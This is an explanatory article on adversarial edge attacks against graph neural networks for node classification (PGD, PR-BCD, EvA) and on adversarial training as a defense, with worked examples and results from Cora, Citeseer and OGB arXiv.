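# Adversarial training for graph neural networks and its pitfalls in transductive settings

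## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and how robustness is tested

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation index, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbors. An attacker who adds or removes a few connections can often make the model misclassify nodes. One defense is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the altered graphs, hoping it will stay accurate if someone later tampers with the edges. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* that this made GNNs considerably more robust without reducing their accuracy on unaltered graphs. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) traced most of that gain to the test setup, which had given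 the model information about the test nodes and their unaltered edges during training.

### Node classification and the GCN

The usual test bed is a citation network. Each node is a paper, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and, in the classic datasets, a column for every word in a fixed vocabulary, with a nonzero entry where the paper contains the word. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins papers $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Most work ignores citation direction, so $A$ is symmetric.

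Labels are scarce. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labeled papers per topic. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven topics, that makes 140 labels, about 5% of the nodes. Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the standard GNN. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \tilde A = A + I .$$

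Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one vector per node, starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that its own features are included. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbors of node $i$ plus one, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. For each node $i$, the formula takes a weighted sum over the node and its neighbors, in which neighbor $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, and then applies a transformation that is the same for every node. Training changes only $W^{(l)}$, and the weights in the sum depend only on how many links the two nodes have, so a GCN cannot learn to give less weight to a particular neighbor.

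A second layer repeats the operation, so papers two steps away also influence the result, and a final step turns the output into class probabilities. The training loss measures errors only on the labeled nodes, although the sums also include the features of unlabeled neighbors.

The edges carry much of the information. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Li, Han and Wu (2018) measured 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for a two-layer network that did not use the graph.

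### What one edge flip does

In an invented example, a single GCN layer reduces every paper to one score, positive for topic 1 and negative for topic 2. Paper $v$ scores +0.5 on its own words and has two neighbors, which score +1 and −1. If all three papers have two neighbors each, every weight is 1/3 and the total for $v$ is +0.17, so the model assigns topic 1.

Now an attacker links $v$ to a fourth paper, which scores −1 and also had two neighbors before. The weight of $v$'s own words drops to 1/4, and the new neighbor enters with weight 1/4. The two old neighbors still cancel, so the total becomes −0.125 and $v$ moves to topic 2. Deleting the link to the +1 neighbor instead would also have moved $v$ to topic 2, with a total of about −0.16.

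Those two moves, adding a link to another class and cutting a link to one's own, are the attacker's best options in a simple theoretical model. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies random two-class graphs in which nodes of the same class link with probability $p$ and nodes of different classes with a smaller probability $q$. It proves that the smallest set of link changes that alters the best possible classifier's decision consists of exactly these moves, and that both have the same effect. It follows from the derivation that each move divides the odds of the true class by $p(1-q)/(q(1-p))$. With $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, the values that fit Cora, the factor is about 4.2. Since most Cora papers have five neighbors or fewer, a few moves can outweigh all the evidence the graph provides about a paper's class.

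To write an attack on the whole graph, Xu and colleagues use a symmetric matrix $S$ of zeros and ones that marks the node pairs to flip:

$$A' = A + C\circ S,\qquad C=\bar A-A .$$

$\bar A$ has a 1 for every edge that is absent from the graph, so $C$ is +1 where the attacker could add an edge and −1 where the attacker could remove one. The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker chooses $S$. Cora has 3,665,278 node pairs, too many to try every combination of flips, so practical attacks let the flips take fractional values and follow the gradient of the model's loss.

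### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could rewire everything, so every robustness test sets a budget. The global budget $\Delta$ caps the number of flipped edges in the whole graph, and a local budget $\Delta_i$ caps the number at node $i$. Papers often state the global budget as $\lVert A'-A\rVert_0\le 2\Delta$, where the norm counts changed entries. The factor of 2 appears because each undirected edge occupies two entries of $A$.

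An attack on many nodes differs from an attack on one because the nodes share a single budget of edge changes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that the attacker has to use this budget selectively, because nodes close to the boundary between two classes take few changes to flip, and changes aimed at a node that the model already misclassifies are wasted.

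To compare graphs of different sizes, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues express the global budget as a share ε of the edges at the attacked nodes:

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon\sum_{u\in T} d_u/2\Big\rfloor ,$$

where $T$ is the set of attacked nodes and $d_u$ the number of neighbors of node $u$. For 270 test papers with Cora's average of 3.9 neighbors, ε = 10% allows 52 flips and ε = 25% allows 131. Nothing in this formula stops the attacker from spending ten of them on one paper; only a local budget does that.

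### When the attack comes, and what the defender knows

An evasion attack changes the graph after training. A poisoning attack changes it before. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write both as the same maximization over the permitted graphs $\Phi(A)$:

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big).$$

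Evasion and poisoning differ in how the parameters $\theta^*$ are obtained. In evasion, they come from training on the clean graph $A$ and stay fixed while the attacker searches. In poisoning, they come from training on the perturbed graph $\tilde A$, so every candidate change also changes the model being attacked, which makes poisoning harder for the attacker than evasion.

A separate distinction concerns the test nodes. In the transductive setting the defender has one graph with $n$ nodes, of which $m$ have labels, and wants the labels of the other $n-m$. Those nodes, their features and their edges are all there during training. In the inductive setting the test nodes are absent from training and join the graph afterwards. The quantity to minimize is then an expectation over graphs that the defender has not seen,

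$$\mathbb E_{(G',y')\sim\mathcal D(G,y)}\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf 1\{f(G')_i\neq y'_i\}\Big],$$

with $G$ the training graph, $G'$ the later one and $I$ the set of new nodes. An inductive training graph may still contain unlabeled nodes, as long as nobody tests the model on them.

| | Transductive: test nodes present during training | Inductive: test nodes arrive later |
|---|---|---|
| **Evasion:** edges change after training | The defender has the test nodes, their features and their clean edges, and can keep a copy. | The defender has a clean training graph and knows nothing of the test nodes, whose edges may be false from the start. |
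| **Poisoning:** edges change before training | The defender has the test nodes and their features, but the edges already include the attacker's changes and no clean copy exists. | The defender has a training graph with false edges in it and knows nothing of the test nodes. |

Mujkanovic and colleagues pair evasion with inductive learning and poisoning with transductive learning, which follows from how people use each kind of model. Someone sorting a closed archive trains the model on that archive and uses its predictions for the same archive, so an attacker has to act before training. Evasion requires the graph to change between training and prediction, as it does when new papers are added. Gosch and colleagues add that robustness at test time matters most where the data also change for innocent reasons, because a malicious edge can pass for an ordinary one there.

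The upper-left cell of the table, transductive evasion, is odd because a defender who holds the clean graph could in principle ignore whatever the attacker does to it. Yet all eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs that Gosch and colleagues list study this case.

### Robust accuracy, attacks and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated budget. For an ordinary GCN on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, Gosch and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.4% without an attack, 54.0% at ε = 10% and 39.3% at ε = 25%. The attack had only a global budget.

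A user wants to know how a model performs in the worst case over all permitted graphs. An attack finds only one bad graph, and a better attack may find a worse one, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's robustness. How close the bound is to the truth depends on how good the attack was. Evaluators therefore ask for an adaptive attack, one built with full knowledge of the model and its defense. Suppose a defense deletes edges between papers with dissimilar words. An attack designed for an undefended GCN will waste much of its budget on edges that the filter removes, which makes the defense look strong. An adaptive attacker adds only edges that pass the filter. Defenses for image models have failed under such attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner got around ten published methods for detecting attacks, and that Athalye and colleagues broke seven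 of the nine defenses they examined.

A certificate approaches the worst case from below. It is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given prediction, and certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and proven stable. For the same model and the same set of permitted changes,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

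Gosch and colleagues use a certificate called sparse smoothing. It runs the model on many random variants of the graph, here 100,000, and takes the majority vote. Each variant is made by dropping each existing edge with probability 0.6 and adding each absent one with probability 0.01. The vote has a statistical guarantee, here at a significance level of 5%. This guarantee covers the voting ensemble, which can be a much worse classifier than the original model. On Citeseer, another citation network, an ordinary GCN reached 72.0% accuracy and its smoothed version 38.3%, and only 1.7% of nodes were both correct and certified against three added edges. The certified and attacked figures published side by side for one GNN are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, though both are useful for comparing models.

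### The datasets

Five citation networks recur throughout this literature. The sizes below follow *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, with each edge counted once.

| Dataset | Papers | Edges | Features | Classes | Average neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 3.90 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.48 |
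| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 4.50 |
| OGB arXiv | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 128 | 40 | 13.67 |

Published node and edge counts for the same dataset differ, mostly because papers preprocess and count the graphs differently. Kipf and Welling list 3,327 nodes for Citeseer because they use the full dataset, while robustness studies often keep only its largest connected component. Some papers also count every edge twice, once per direction. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) does this when it gives 15,962 edges for Cora-ML. Double counting also doubles an attack budget set as a percentage of edges. Five percent of Cora-ML's edges is 399 flips on the single count and 798, the figure Gosch, Geisler and colleagues quote, on the double count.

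Results on the four small graphs are weak evidence for small differences between methods. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, cite an audit that found features giving away the label for 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of CiteSeer's, and they note that different GNNs score almost the same on such graphs. Sampling error is also a problem, since 270 test papers and an accuracy near 80% give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points on one split. OGB arXiv, a dataset introduced in *Open Graph Benchmark*, is far larger and is split by date, with papers up to 2017 for training, papers from 2018 for validation and papers from 2019 onward for testing. Newer studies still use the small graphs. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (2025) includes Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed alongside OGB arXiv, and *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?* (2025) uses Cora,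 PubMed and a sample of 2,107 papers from OGB arXiv.

### Where adversarial training comes from

The idea appeared earlier in image recognition, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. In 2017, Madry and colleagues responded by training on such pictures, generating new ones against the current model as it learned, and this remains one of the few defenses that work. Xu and colleagues applied the same formulation to graphs, where it fits less well for two reasons. Each picture has its own budget, whereas the nodes of a graph share edges and often a budget. A person can also confirm at a glance that an altered picture still shows a cat, but not that a paper with three false citations still has the same topic.

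## How a projected-gradient attack chooses edges

The attack that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019 starts from the matrix $S$ that marks which node pairs to flip. Because $S$ is symmetric and no node links to itself, the entries above the diagonal are enough. They form a vector $s$ with one entry for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ node pairs, and the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{s}\ \mathcal L(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i\le\Delta,\qquad s_i\in\{0,1\},$$

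where $\mathcal L(s)$ is the loss of the trained network on the altered graph. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

The attacker cannot take small steps while every entry must be 0 or 1, so Xu and colleagues relax the problem by letting each entry take any value from 0 to 1. An absent edge with $s_i=0.3$ becomes an edge of weight 0.3, and an existing edge with $s_i=0.3$ keeps a weight of 0.7. A GCN can process this graph without modification because its layers can multiply and sum fractional weights just as they do 0s and 1s. Backpropagation then gives the slope of the loss for every node pair at once. Where the slope is positive, increasing $s_i$ slightly would hurt the network.

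Each round begins with a step along these slopes:

$$a=s^{(t-1)}+\eta_t\nabla\mathcal L\big(s^{(t-1)}\big).$$

Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds with $\eta_t=200/\sqrt t$, so the step factor fell from 200 to about 14. Their attack used a separately trained model's predictions for the test papers instead of the true labels.

### Returning to the budget

After the step, some entries of $a$ may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed $\Delta$. The attacker replaces $a$ with the nearest point that respects both limits, which means minimizing $\tfrac12\sum_i(s_i-a_i)^2$ over the permitted $s$. To handle the budget, add a price $\mu\ge 0$ for each unit of it:

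$$\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12(s_i-a_i)^2+\mu s_i\Big)-\mu\Delta .$$

For a given $\mu$, each entry now has a term of its own, and setting the derivative to zero gives $s_i=a_i-\mu$. If that value falls outside the range, the nearer end of the range is best. The solution is therefore

$$s_i=\operatorname{clip}(a_i-\mu,\,0,\,1).$$

If clipping alone leaves a sum of at most $\Delta$, then $\mu=0$ and the projection is finished. Otherwise the nearest point uses the whole budget, and $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the clipped entries sum to exactly $\Delta$.

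If four node pairs have scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.2 and the budget is one flip, clipping gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. These sum to 2, which exceeds the budget, so a positive $\mu$ must be subtracted from each score before clipping. If three entries stay above zero, their sum is $2-3\mu$, and setting this to 1 gives $\mu=1/3$. The projected values are 0.567, 0.367, 0.067 and 0.

Halving the clipped scores would also have met the budget, but it would have left the third pair with 0.2. Subtracting the same amount from every score reduces weak candidates by a larger proportion and sets many of them to exactly zero.

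With millions of pairs, the attacker doesn't know in advance which entries will end up at 0 or 1, so it finds $\mu$ by bisection. Bisection works because the clipped sum never rises as $\mu$ grows. Xu and colleagues search between $\min(a)-1$, where every entry becomes 1, and $\max(a)$, where every entry becomes 0. In the example, $\mu$ has to be positive, so the search can run from 0 to 0.9. The midpoint, 0.45, gives a sum of 0.70, which is too low, so $\mu$ must be smaller. The next midpoint, 0.225, gives 1.325, and the next, 0.3375, gives 0.9875. Each trial halves the interval, so about ten trials fix $\mu$ to within 0.001.

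### From fractions back to edges

After the last round, the attacker has a vector of fractions and must turn it into a graph. Xu and colleagues treat each $s_i$ as the probability of flipping pair $i$. They draw 20 random graphs this way, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest.

In the example, a draw flips exactly one pair about half of the time, no pair 26% of the time and two or more pairs 24% of the time, so about five of the 20 draws would break the budget. The remaining draws would almost certainly include a graph with only the first pair flipped and very probably one with only the second. The attacker can then measure the damage from each flip instead of assuming that the first does more because its value is 0.567 and the second's is 0.367. The third pair has about a 31% chance of appearing alone in at least one draw.

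Besides the random draws, Geisler and colleagues include as a candidate the graph made by flipping the $\Delta$ pairs with the highest values. This graph is within the budget, so the attack always has a valid graph to return.

The attacker has to wait until the end to round, because rounding earlier can erase progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an entry that rises from 0 to 0.2 and returns to 0 if the attacker rounds immediately. That paper says standard PGD rounds at every step, but Xu and colleagues round only once, after the last step.

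With a budget of 5% of the edges, the projected-gradient attack raised the share of misclassified test papers on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack reached 25.2%, and DICE, a simple rule that deletes links within a class and adds links between classes, reached 18.9%. On Citeseer, the share rose from 28.9% to 36.0%, against 34.6% for the greedy attack. These figures come from attacks that maximize cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and later work found better losses for attacks.

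### Which loss to maximize

The attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a smoother substitute. Let $z_c$ be the network's raw score for class $c$, before the final step turns scores into probabilities, and let $c^*$ be the true class. The quantity

$$m=\max_{c\ne c^*}z_c-z_{c^*}$$

is negative while the network classifies the node correctly and positive once it does not. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_{c^*}$, where $p_{c^*}$ is the probability of the true class. With two classes it equals $\log(1+e^m)$, and its slope in $m$ is $1-p_{c^*}$. The slope is close to zero for a node that the network confidently gets right and close to one for a node that it confidently gets wrong.

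The table gives the slopes for three nodes in the two-class case: one safely correct ($m=-3$), one barely correct ($m=-0.2$) and one already misclassified ($m=3$). The last column gives the accuracy Geisler and colleagues measured for an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML after a PGD attack with each loss. The GCN's accuracy without an attack was 82.7%, and the attack budget was 10% of all edges in the graph.

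| Loss | Formula | Slope at $m=-3$ | Slope at $m=-0.2$ | Slope at $m=3$ | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_{c^*}$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 72.0% |
| Margin | $m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | $\min(m,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | cross-entropy over correct nodes only | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | $\tanh(m)$ | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 66.2% |

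An attack that maximizes cross-entropy concentrates most on nodes that are already misclassified, which wastes part of the shared budget. Geisler and colleagues saw this effect on one-layer GCNs with a 1% budget. In some runs, accuracy dropped during the first rounds and then recovered almost to its original level, while cross-entropy kept rising.

The plain margin loss treats all nodes alike, so the attack also uses edge flips on nodes that are already misclassified. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which Carlini and Wagner used against image classifiers, gives no further gain once a node crosses the decision boundary, but it does not favor nodes near the boundary. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes and gets none of them misclassified. Xu and colleagues had also tried a version of this loss and found little difference from cross-entropy, with 27.8%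 of test papers misclassified on Cora and 37.1% on Citeseer.

Geisler and colleagues prove that attacking the nodes nearest the decision boundary first is optimal if the attacked nodes do not influence one another and nodes with larger margins take more edge flips to misclassify. On Cora-ML, the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins took one flip each.

Masked cross-entropy ignores nodes that are already misclassified and favors those near the decision boundary, so by this argument it should do well. It does in a greedy attack, but under PGD it was slightly weaker than ordinary cross-entropy, and the projection is a likely reason. Once a flip has pushed a node across the boundary, the masked loss gives that flip no further gradient. The projection still subtracts $\mu$ from every entry in every round, so the flip loses weight until the node returns to its correct class and the cycle starts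 again. Geisler and colleagues also saw such oscillations with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The tanh margin keeps a positive gradient past the boundary, so the attack pushes the node a safe distance beyond it before the gradient fades.

The advantage of the tanh margin depends on the budget and the model. On OGB arXiv, a loss that puts more weight on confident nodes worked better at budgets above 7.5% of the edges, when the attacker could change enough edges to attack harder targets. Cross-entropy was also slightly better against Soft Median GDC, a GNN that replaces the weighted average over neighbors with something closer to a median. Its accuracy was 74.5% under cross-entropy and 75.8% under the tanh margin, though both attacks were computed on an ordinary GCN and then transferred.

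### Fourteen billion variables

Cora's 3,665,278 node pairs, one variable each, are no trouble for a modern computer. For OGB arXiv the count is

$$\frac{169{,}343\times169{,}342}{2}=14{,}338{,}441{,}153 .$$

OGB arXiv has 63 times as many nodes as the smaller graph and about 3,900 times as many variables. At four bytes each, the variables alone take 57 GB, and the attack must also store their gradients and the network's intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues report that an attack on the full matrix already takes around 20 GB on Pubmed, which has fewer than 20,000 nodes. If memory grows with the square of the number of nodes, the same attack on OGB arXiv would need about 1.5 TB.

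The attack can both add and remove edges, so it needs gradients for absent edges as well as existing ones. Storing only the existing edges would take far less memory, but the attacker would have no gradients for choosing which edges to add.

PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) keeps only a random block of $b$ node pairs in memory. Geisler and colleagues start all of them at zero, take a gradient step for these pairs only, and project onto the budget as in PGD. Then they replace the pairs left at zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is still above zero, they also replace the weakest pairs, so that half of the block is always new.

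Suppose the four pairs from the earlier example were the whole block. After the projection, their values are 0.567, 0.367, 0.067 and 0. The attacker keeps the first two and replaces the other two, even though one of them is above zero, with random pairs that start at zero. In the next round, the new pairs and the kept pairs share the same budget of one flip.

After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs in the block and fine-tunes the values of those that remain with a shrinking step size. It then returns to the round with the highest loss and samples discrete edge flips from the values at that round. Apart from the memory for the network itself, memory use grows with the block size $b$ instead of $n^2$, and the block only has to be larger than the budget. PGD is the special case in which the block contains every pair and none are replaced. The projection still limits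 only the total number of flips; a later variant, LR-BCD, also limits the flips at each node.

Most node pairs never enter the block. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a defended GCN on OGB arXiv with a block of one million pairs, 200 rounds of replacement and 50 rounds of fine-tuning. Even if every replacement round had brought in a new block, the attack would have examined at most 1.4% of all pairs.

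The attack can succeed while searching only a random block of node pairs because many flips are nearly interchangeable. To get a paper misclassified, an attacker needs a link to some paper from another class, and a graph with 40 classes has many of those. A random block of one million pairs contains about 12 candidate links for each paper, and over successive rounds the attack keeps the useful ones and replaces the rest.

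On Cora-ML, where both attacks are feasible, PR-BCD reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy to 64.5% and PGD reduced it to 66.2%, so using random blocks did not weaken the attack there. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, and that extra rounds could partly make up for a small block. Training a GCN on OGB arXiv and attacking it for 500 rounds took less than two minutes. On a product network with 2.4 million nodes, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a neural network that ignores the graph. The attack's modest computing requirements also make it practical to rerun many times, as adversarial training requires.

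*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the method to financial networks in which several edges can join the same two nodes. Relaxing the adjacency matrix would merge these parallel edges, so its attack gives each edge a rewiring probability and a score for every possible new endpoint. It optimizes both by gradient descent and samples whole graphs at the end.

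### How close the attack comes to the worst case

PR-BCD solves PGD's memory problem but shares its other weakness, which is that it optimizes fractional edge weights while the attack must flip whole edges. The gradient describes the effect of a slight change in a weight, but the attacker then changes the weight from 0 to 1. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows cases in which the gradient predicts a lower loss but the complete flip raises it.

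Some pairs of flips lower the loss separately but raise it together. A gradient cannot reveal this because it measures each flip's effect in isolation. One flip can also weaken another's effect. Linking paper $v$ to a paper $u$ from another class makes $v$ harder to classify correctly, and linking $u$ to papers from $v$'s class does the same to $u$. But in a two-layer GCN, $u$ then passes some of the signal from $v$'s class on to $v$, so the first flip does less damage than it would alone.

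A hint of this gap appeared in the 2021 results. A greedy attack that flips whole edges at each step, combined with masked cross-entropy, reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 64.1%, slightly below the 66.2% from PGD with the tanh margin. PGD was stronger against several defended models, though.

Gradient attacks do well when the budget is a single flip, where interactions between flips cannot matter. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks on single nodes under one protocol, with tuned models and a mix of easy and hard targets. One flip by PR-BCD, computed on a stand-in model, made a GCN misclassify 32.1% of the targets on Cora and 34.5% on Citeseer. The figures for PGD were 29.3% on Cora and 25.5% on Citeseer. Each figure comes from 750 attacks, so the gap between PR-BCD and PGD could be due to chance on Cora but is too large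 for that on Citeseer. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graph, Nettack, an older attack on single nodes, did better than PR-BCD on both datasets. They warn that the choice of target nodes and the training of the attacked model can change such rankings.

Direct search works better than gradients at larger budgets. EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of node pairs to flip, and measures the network's accuracy under each one. It then keeps the best candidates, combines parts of them, and changes some entries at random. In attacks on single nodes, PR-BCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

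In attacks on many nodes at once, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack, on average across the experiments. The gap varied considerably. On a network of Amazon computer products, with ε = 5%, accuracy fell to 66.9% under PR-BCD and 65.7% under EvA.

PR-BCD already used the tanh margin, so the choice of loss does not explain the difference. But that choice also matters for search. On Cora-ML at ε = 5%, a basic genetic search left the model with 78.9% accuracy when guided by cross-entropy and 54.0% when guided by accuracy itself.

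Akhondzadeh and colleagues raised PR-BCD's block size from 500 to 4 million pairs and gave it more rounds, with no noticeable gain, whereas EvA kept improving with larger populations. PR-BCD did improve on OGB arXiv when they attacked the nodes in groups, one after another, so the ordinary version had missed more harmful edge changes that its budget allowed. EvA has to run the network far more often than a gradient attack does, so repeating it inside a training loop takes a lot of computation. The extra computation is easier to accommodate in a final test, where robust accuracy measured with PR-BCD alone may be several points too high.

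## Training against the attack: the loop and the first results

An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the permitted graph that raises the loss most. Adversarial training chooses the weights so that the loss stays low even on that graph:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i$ is the network's prediction for node $i$ on the altered graph, $\ell$ is the loss for one node, and the sum runs over the $m$ labeled nodes. Ordinary training minimizes the same sum on the clean graph $A$.

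The order of the minimum and the maximum matters. In this objective the developer commits to the weights $\theta$ and the attacker then responds to them, as in an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack the attacker moves first and the developer trains on the result. Writing $L$ for the whole sum, the two cases satisfy

$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde A}L\ \ \ge\ \ \max_{\tilde A}\min_\theta L ,$$

so a network that has to commit first can never guarantee a lower loss than one that trains after the attack. Xu and colleagues derive this relation for their edge attack in the 2019 paper. They add that the two problems are not equivalent, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights.

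### The training loop

Solving the objective exactly would require finding the worst graph for every possible setting of the weights. In practice, the developer alternates between a short attack and a small weight update. The version below follows the pseudocode by Gosch and colleagues, but changes the plus sign in their weight update to the minus sign that gradient descent needs.

```
start with random weights θ and best = infinity

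repeat 10 times:                            # warm-up on the clean graph
    θ = θ − α · gradient of loss(θ, clean graph)

repeat for at most 3,000 rounds in total:
    G' = attack(θ, clean training graph)    # weights fixed, 20 steps
    θ  = θ − α · gradient of loss(θ, G')    # graph fixed, one step
    V' = attack(θ, clean validation graph)  # weights fixed, 20 steps
    if loss(θ, V') < best:
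        best = loss(θ, V') and save θ
    stop after 200 rounds without a new best

return the saved θ
```

Each attack starts from the clean graph, so changes do not accumulate from round to round. The warm-up makes training more stable because a network with random weights has learned nothing about the classes, and the gradients of its loss are a poor indicator of which edges matter.

The developer keeps the version of the network that performs best on the validation nodes under attack. Selecting by loss on a clean validation graph would favor versions that do well without an attack, which might not be the most robust. But if 20 steps of the attack fail to find the harmful edges, the developer may save a network that a longer attack would break.

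Each round of this training therefore takes 41 gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one. The attack on the training graph takes 20, the weight update takes one, and the attack on the validation graph takes another 20. The final test can use a much longer attack because it happens only once. Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD for 400 steps in that test, followed by 100 steps of fine-tuning.

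They used the tanh margin as the loss for both the attack and the weight updates. The slope of the tanh margin is close to zero for nodes that the network confidently misclassifies, so these nodes have almost no influence on the weight updates.

The 2019 loop of Xu and colleagues instead uses cross-entropy throughout and runs for a fixed 1,000 rounds, with 20 projected-gradient steps in each. Each round's attack continues from the fractional edge changes of the previous round rather than restarting from the clean graph. As written, the loop never rounds these changes during training, so the network trains on graphs with fractional edges and is given whole edge flips only in the test.

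### Why alternating steps only approximate the objective

A toy case with one weight, $\theta$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the attacker can choose between two graphs, $P$ with loss $(\theta-1)^2$ and $Q$ with loss $(\theta+1)^2$. The worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where both losses equal 1.

Training starts at $\theta=0.1$. Graph $Q$ has the higher loss, 1.21, so the attack returns $Q$. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to −0.12. Now $P$ has the higher loss, 1.25, and the next step moves the weight back to about 0.10. The weight keeps crossing the optimum because every update that lowers the loss on one graph raises it on the other. Smaller steps would keep the weight closer to zero.

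A weak attack causes a more serious failure. If the attack finds only $P$, training moves the weight to 1 and the training loss falls to zero. The loss on $Q$ is then 4, which is four times the worst-case loss at the best weight, and the training record doesn't show this.

On a real graph, the attacker has far more than two options, and 20 gradient steps on fractional edges will rarely find the most damaging one. The loss that the developer minimizes therefore underestimates the worst-case loss. Image classifiers have the same problem, but their pixel values are continuous, so the attack can work on them directly. On graphs, the difference between fractional and whole edge changes adds further error.

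### What Xu and colleagues found in 2019

Xu and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora with 140 labeled papers and on Citeseer with 120. They tested on 1,000 papers from each dataset and repeated every experiment on five random splits. The attacker could flip up to 5% of the edges, about 264 on Cora, during both training and testing. The table gives the share of test papers that each network misclassified.

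| | Cora, ordinary training | Cora, adversarial training | Citeseer, ordinary training | Citeseer, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 18.2% | 18.1% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| After the PGD attack | 28.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 32.2% |

On Cora, the attack added 9.8 percentage points of error to the ordinary GCN and 3.9 to the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training removed about 60% of the added error. On Citeseer it removed about half. The standard deviations across splits were 0.4 points or less, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

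These figures also support the claim that adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on the clean graph, at least for a budget of 5%. The picture changes at larger budgets. Xu and colleagues trained separate networks on Cora with budgets from 5% to 20% and attacked each one with the same range of budgets:

| Training | Error without an attack | Under a 5% attack | Under a 10% attack | Under a 15% attack | Under a 20% attack |
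|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Adversarial, 5% budget | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial, 10% budget | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, 15% budget | 20.2% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, 20% budget | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

Clean error rises with the training budget, by 3.2 points in all. Xu and colleagues recommend training at 10%, which costs about one point.

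For every attack budget, the best network was the one trained at that budget. Training at 5% gave almost no protection against a 10% attack, lowering the error only from 32.7% for the ordinary GCN, which had no adversarial training, to 32.1%. Going from a 5% to a 10% attack raised this network's error by 10.1 points and the ordinary GCN's by 4.8. Training at 20% helped little against a 5% attack, lowering the error from 27.9% to 26.5%. A defender would thus have to guess the attacker's budget fairly well. The pattern suggests that each network had adapted to the graphs that attacks of one size produce.

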